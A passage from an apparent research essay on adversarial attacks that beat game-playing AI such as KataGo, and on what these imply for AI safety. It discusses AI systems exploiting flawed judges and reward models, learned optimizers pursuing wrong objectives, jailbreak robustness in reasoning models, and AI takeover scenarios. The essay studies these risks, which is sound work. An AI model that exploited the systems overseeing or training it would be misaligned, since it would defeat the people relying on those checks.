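The attack's win rate levelled off at 90.1% against ByteRL but only 61.9% against the searching program with 16 samples. The searching program may have been the stronger of the two in this test, although Rubin describes them as evenly matched. It won 50.5% of its matches against ByteRL when it used 64 samples and didn't know the opponent's deck. Under attack, it used fewer samples but knew which cards the deck contained, and Rubin found that this knowledge helps. If the two programs were evenly matched, then the 28-point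 gap in how well they resisted a trained opponent did not show up in ordinary matches.

The experiment also does not show how much of the protection came from search. Rubin did not attack the same network without search, and that network differs from ByteRL's. When the search used 64 samples instead of 16, the attacker's win rate rose to 69.3%, so a wider search did not protect the program better. Hidden cards also create a problem that Go does not have. A program that searches each sampled hand separately can plan as if it will later know which hand the opponent holds. An attacker could exploit that even if the value head were accurate.

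### More accurate evaluators

An evaluator with fewer errors would leave less for an attacker to find. AlphaZero's value head learns from the final results of its own games, so a later mistake by either side can give a position the wrong label. Boige and colleagues instead trained a network to match the value of the best available move:

target(position) = max over moves of [reward − estimated value for the opponent after the move]

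They compared this method with an AlphaZero-style program on Connect Four, Hex on a 7 by 7 board, and artificial games with known values. The new method learned more accurate values and guided deeper searches better. So at least in these games, some of the errors in AlphaZero's evaluator come from how it learns, and a simple change can reduce them.

But these results concern average error, and an evaluator can improve on average while keeping a rare but serious flaw. Boige and colleagues also had their programs play against perfect solvers, a harder test because a solver takes advantage of every mistake that changes the result. However, a solver does not look for positions that its opponent misjudges. When all its moves lose, the Hex solver picks one arbitrarily, whereas a trained adversary would pick the one most likely to cause a mistake. Boige and colleagues did not measure exploitability.

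### Programs built to approximate an equilibrium

Many poker programs aim for a Nash equilibrium but can fall far short of it. Timbers and colleagues attacked a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Their attacker won 1.26 big blinds per hand, a big blind being the larger of the two forced bets. An older method, local best response, had won as much as 4.02 when it was not allowed to raise in the first two betting rounds. This form of poker has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so programs usually solve a simplified version with fewer bet sizes, and an opponent can exploit what the simplification leaves out. Slumbot plays from a strategy calculated in advance and has no learned evaluator, so a program can be highly exploitable without one.

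DeepStack, another poker program, is more like KataGo because it searches during play and uses neural networks to value the positions where the search stops. Its developers reported in 2017 that the local best response attack could not profit against it. This is encouraging, but the attack looks only a short way ahead and can miss much of a player's exploitability. Against a player making random moves in a simpler form of poker, local best response found 5,690 of a possible 8,800 units of exploitability, while Timbers and colleagues' trained attacker found 7,960.

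DeepNash, the Stratego program trained towards an equilibrium, plays without search, so it cannot show whether this kind of training would protect a program that searches. Nobody appears to have published a trained attack on it in the full game either.

### How general is the weakness?

Chess programs and Go programs other than KataGo also make serious misjudgements that survive at least some search. The evidence that an opponent can turn such errors into wins is much narrower. Trained attackers have beaten strong searching programs at Go and at one card game, though hidden information is another possible explanation for the card game wins. Of these attackers, only those trained against KataGo are known to lose to ordinary players.

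Other programs of this kind therefore probably have some exploitable errors, though a novice may not be able to beat them. Chess would be a particularly useful test, because its programs are superhuman and both players see the whole position. A convincing attempt would train an adversary against Leela Chess Zero with increasing amounts of search, then check whether the adversary loses to ordinary players. The attempt would probably need a large budget, as the attack on KataGo did.

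## What has been argued from these results about search and AI safety?

Many plans for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, use one AI system to train or check another. Adam Gleave, who led the attacks on KataGo, argues from them in *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* (2023) that such plans fail if the system doing the checking has flaws that the other can exploit. Other writers have drawn different lessons from the same games, and a few find the results reassuring.

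### Does capability bring robustness?

According to Gleave, people working on AI safety have often assumed that AI systems will become hard to fool as they become more capable. This assumes that models make absurd mistakes because they understand their subject poorly, and that a model that performs at least as well as people must understand the subject at least as well as they do. KataGo is a counterexample to the second premise, since on average it plays far better than any human but misjudges loops that an amateur handles correctly almost every time.

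Tseng and colleagues give three reasons why robustness should have been easy to achieve in Go. Go programs are far stronger than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and nothing forces a trade-off between ordinary strength and resistance to attack, because the aim of the game is to beat a hostile opponent. Image classifiers, by contrast, do seem to face such a trade-off. Gleave's example is DensePure, which in 2022 was the best method for guaranteeing resistance to small changes in an image. It labelled 84% of unaltered images correctly, a level ordinary classifiers had reached four years earlier. KataGo's weakness needs an explanation other than this trade-off.

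Gleave accepts that greater capability often improves robustness somewhat. He also accepts that a system both general and as capable as a person might be robust, a possibility that experiments on Go programs cannot test. He suggests measuring how fast capability and robustness each grow with scale. If robustness grows more slowly, the gap between average and worst-case performance will widen even while both improve.

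In *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy* (2023), the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy wrote that she was surprised a person could learn the trick without colossal effort, though not that a trained program could beat KataGo. She took this as some evidence that deep learning lacks something important to human intelligence. She argued that a human professional might fall for a strange trick once, but probably not twice.

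Several commenters object that no human player has ever faced such a test. The adversary practised against a frozen copy of KataGo for as long as its makers could afford. One commenter imagines a program that repeatedly travels back in time to play the same Go professional millions of times. It might well find a blind spot that a weaker player could learn to exploit. Another commenter argues that people remember their losses or hear about other people's, whereas a program keeps losing in the same way until someone retrains it.

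These replies weaken any claim that people have no such blind spots, since nobody has tested people in the same way. But they don't show that capability brings robustness. Anyone with a copy of a program can attack it in ways that nobody can attack a person, so the program has to withstand a harder test. The replies also don't explain the retraining results. Someone who understands one loop attack can usually defend against the others, but KataGo's networks kept losing to new variations after training on the old ones. This supports Kosoy's view better than the original attack did, though the evidence comes from one game and from networks that learned mostly by self-play.

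*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* treats KataGo's error as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners studying the same world tend to arrive at the same concepts. Liberties are among the most basic of Go's few concepts, yet KataGo seems to have learned only an approximation of them. That approximation is good enough to win almost every ordinary game, so the result is mainly evidence against the version of the hypothesis in which high performance guarantees the right concept.

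### Iterated amplification

Gleave's essay also compares KataGo's training with a proposal by alignment researcher Paul Christiano in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). The proposal starts from AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. Like KataGo, AlphaGo Zero trained its network to imitate its own search, so the network and the search improved together.

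Christiano wants to keep this loop but replace the tree search. In one version, the model can at first answer only easy questions. A slower process answers a harder question by splitting it into pieces, giving each piece to a copy of the model, and combining the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the process repeats. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes this for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly.

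Such a training loop needs a slow process that can expose each of the model's serious errors, not just one that makes fewer errors on average. KataGo's search did make fewer errors on average than its network, and training passed that improvement on. But the network continued to misjudge loops of stones, because the search seldom exposed this error and so had little correction to pass on. Gleave writes that tree search helped KataGo but "ultimately did not save it".

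Christiano's case for amplification depended on the slow process preserving the model's alignment, and he did not promise that it would repair every flaw. He wrote that tree search aimed at a simple goal in the real world would fail this condition, but that letting a well-meaning model "think longer" might meet it. Splitting up questions could also catch mistakes that tree search misses. For example, to find how many liberties a group has, a careful process could count them one at a time and keep a list, which averaging network estimates does not do. But this helps only if the process includes that question, and KataGo's network gave little indication that it was worth including.

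KataGo kept its error even though Go has an advantage that most uses of amplification would lack. As a commenter on Christiano's post points out, every finished game, even one full of blunders, has a winner, so the search is partly grounded in actual results. OpenAI likewise says that AlphaGo Zero's method strengthens an existing training signal, whereas amplification starts with no direct signal for the hard tasks.

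On the other hand, no part of Christiano's scheme has to benefit from the model's failures. In his essay, Gleave rates several alignment plans by how able and how motivated one system would be to exploit another. He rates the imitation-based form of amplification high for ability and low for motive, which makes it a medium risk overall. He rates training a system to score well with a learned judge as high risk. A model that questions copies of itself has reason to avoid questions they would answer badly. But if one bad answer gets in, it can spread through all the answers built on it. KataGo's history fits this assessment, since its flaw did little visible harm for years and then led to losses once an opponent was trained to exploit it.

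A related test is possible with language models, which can spend extra computation on longer written reasoning before they answer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. When the models had a clear rule to follow, longer reasoning often reduced the attack success rate towards zero, without any training against those attacks. It helped little when attackers could rephrase a harmful request until it was unclear whether answering broke a rule. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar gains in open models. One of them, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of planted instructions with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens (pieces of words) and about 75% with 16,000. But when the researchers counted harmful content in the reasoning itself,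 which some systems show to users, longer reasoning made the models less safe. The closest parallel to KataGo is in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), which used altered images to mislead models that read both pictures and text. Extra computation helped models that had already trained on altered images but did little for the others. Similarly, search corrects KataGo quickly where its network is nearly right but slowly where the network is badly wrong. The similarity ends there, because written reasoning is not a tree search and no game rules determine whether its conclusion is correct.

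### Is explicit search the most dangerous kind of optimization?

Some people have the opposite worry, that search may work too well. The usual starting point is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible actions or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because it does not search for ways to do so.

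One concern is that training might produce a system that searches for the wrong thing. Suppose an agent learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red objects, and it would behave the same way in training in either case. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it might find its way expertly to a red chair. A system that had learned only fixed habits might get lost, but one that searches can work out new ways to reach its objective, and it may take extreme actions that its makers never intended.

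Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to show why training might favour search. Training has a total effort P to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs different behaviour. Giving the system the ability to search with power x uses up f(x) of that effort. The optimization applied to any one situation is then

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Effort spent on habits must be divided among the kinds of situation, while search applies in full to whichever one comes up. Suppose there are 100 units of effort to spend, and each unit of search takes two. With one kind of situation, spending everything on habits gives 100 and spending everything on search gives 50. With ten kinds, habits give 10 for each and search still gives 50. The paper mentions Go and chess as games where habits alone have not been enough, although programmers wrote the search in those programs by hand.

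KataGo is a reason to doubt this model's assumption that the x in the formula is the same in every situation. KataGo's search depends on learned policy and value heads, and it is much weaker in positions with loops of stones. A search that relies on learned judgement is therefore less dependable in unfamiliar situations than the formula implies.

Hubinger and colleagues worry about any optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective, so the claim that explicit search is the most dangerous form of optimization also goes further than their paper. They assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but add in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

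### A wrong estimate and a wrong objective

KataGo searches for winning moves, as its makers intended, but it loses these games because its value head wrongly estimates who is winning. Its losses are therefore not an example of the danger in the maze story. The rules of Go determine the right answer, and with unlimited visits the search would find it by playing every line to the end and replacing each estimate with a real result.

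No amount of search corrects a wrong objective. Imagine a Go program whose makers rewarded it for capturing as many stones as possible. More search would make it better at capturing stones, and it would go on throwing away games that it could have won. In symbols, the value that an unlimited search gives to a position s tends to

V_R(s), the value of s under best play for the reward R

Errors in the network's estimates disappear from this limit, but an error in R stays.

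The pass-adversary shows how to tell the two flaws apart. A little search was enough to stop KataGo from passing, whereas a program aiming to win by human scoring would have kept passing however long it searched. The defeat therefore does not look like a mismatch of objectives, although the complaint that KataGo lost on a technicality makes it sound like one.

Go is poorly suited to studying wrong objectives. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, notes that people often see no difference between alignment and capability in a Go program and measure both on a single scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky raises an alignment problem in his objections to Christiano's proposal, published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that a system with well-meaning parts can still serve a bad end, because each part may carry out one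 step of a calculation without understanding the purpose of the whole. KataGo provides no evidence for or against this.

Outside games, the two flaws can be the same flaw. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer, and then train another system to score well with it. The reward model only estimates what people want, but it serves as the objective during training. In Go, the true result replaces the estimate when the game ends, but this training has no equivalent step. Search would eventually correct an error in the estimate in Go, whereas further optimization against a reward model can teach the system to produce answers that the model wrongly scores highly.

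### Does search seek out what the evaluator overrates?

A statistical reason to expect this is that the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high. If the estimates for ten equally good moves have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest will be about 0.15 too high on average. With a hundred moves, it will be about 0.25 too high. A planner without an opponent could therefore drift into situations that its evaluator overrates. In Go, the opponent's turns in the search tree have the opposite effect, because the search favours positions that look bad for KataGo at those turns.

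The Go results show little sign that search steers KataGo towards positions its network overrates. Large endangered loops are rare in ordinary games, which suggests that KataGo does not steer towards them unaided. This evidence is limited, because an opponent with the same value head would also overrate the loop and try to prevent it. Wang and colleagues' tests of deeper search provide stronger evidence. In their test positions, the losing moves led to positions that the network overrated, and extra search generally moved KataGo away from those moves. KataGo did readily close loops when an opponent arranged the stones for it, but the adversary had found those arrangements through training.

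Gleave worries most about training one AI system against another's judgement. A system rewarded by a learned judge can raise its score by exploiting the judge's mistakes, much as the adversary trained against KataGo learned to win by exploiting KataGo's. He notes that reward models for language models have given high scores to gibberish, so developers penalize the language model for straying too far from its original version.

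A commenter on the essay doubts that the judge needs to be robust. The commenter argues that when the trained system finds an exploit, people will notice the bad answers and correct the judge, so a fragile judge only increases the human feedback needed. Gleave replies that the increase could be enormous if nearly every exploit needs its own correction.

Over nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, the repairs took far less computing than the attacks, so a defender that only has to keep up with the current attacker may have enough computing power to do so. But attackers kept finding new exploits. A computer can also always determine who won a game of Go, whereas people may not recognize a bad answer to a question that is too hard for them.

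Gleave also suggests that each time developers correct the judge, they could return the trained system to an earlier version and retrain it, so that it keeps nothing it learned from the exploit. The judge would then only need to resist exploits it had already been corrected for. KataGo's retrained networks mostly resisted the attacks they had been trained against, though new attacks still beat them.

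### Could people defeat a brittle planner?

One commenter on Kosoy's post finds some comfort in the attacks, suggesting that the first superintelligent systems will probably have several vulnerabilities of this kind, which people could use as a third line of defence. Kosoy also finds comfort in them, reasoning that if deep learning is worse than human intelligence in some basic way, the weakness should show up elsewhere too, which would make the more dramatic stories of an AI takeover less likely.

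Gleave partly agrees. He says the mistakes look like incompetence and, other things being equal, suggest that transformative AI is further off. But he argues that forecasts should already have taken such mistakes into account, because researchers had known about them for about a decade. KataGo kept getting stronger while versions of the flaw remained.

The usual reply, which another commenter on Kosoy's post repeats, is that an AI system does not have to withstand every attack to take over the world. KataGo still beats nearly everyone who doesn't know the trick, and finding the trick took a great deal of training against a frozen copy of it. Developers who hold a copy of a dangerous system could search it for weaknesses the same way before release, which is a good reason to test it early. Once the system was acting against them, they might have no exact copy to practise on and only one chance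 to use a weakness they had found, and the system might change after its first defeat.

Gleave's main reply is that he fears a capable system with bad aims will exploit the weaker systems that people use to train, check or restrain it, and does not expect a catastrophe to come directly from an AI system that someone has tricked. Defeating a hostile planner through its blind spots therefore depends on those weaker systems having fewer blind spots than the planner, and the Go results give no reason to expect that.
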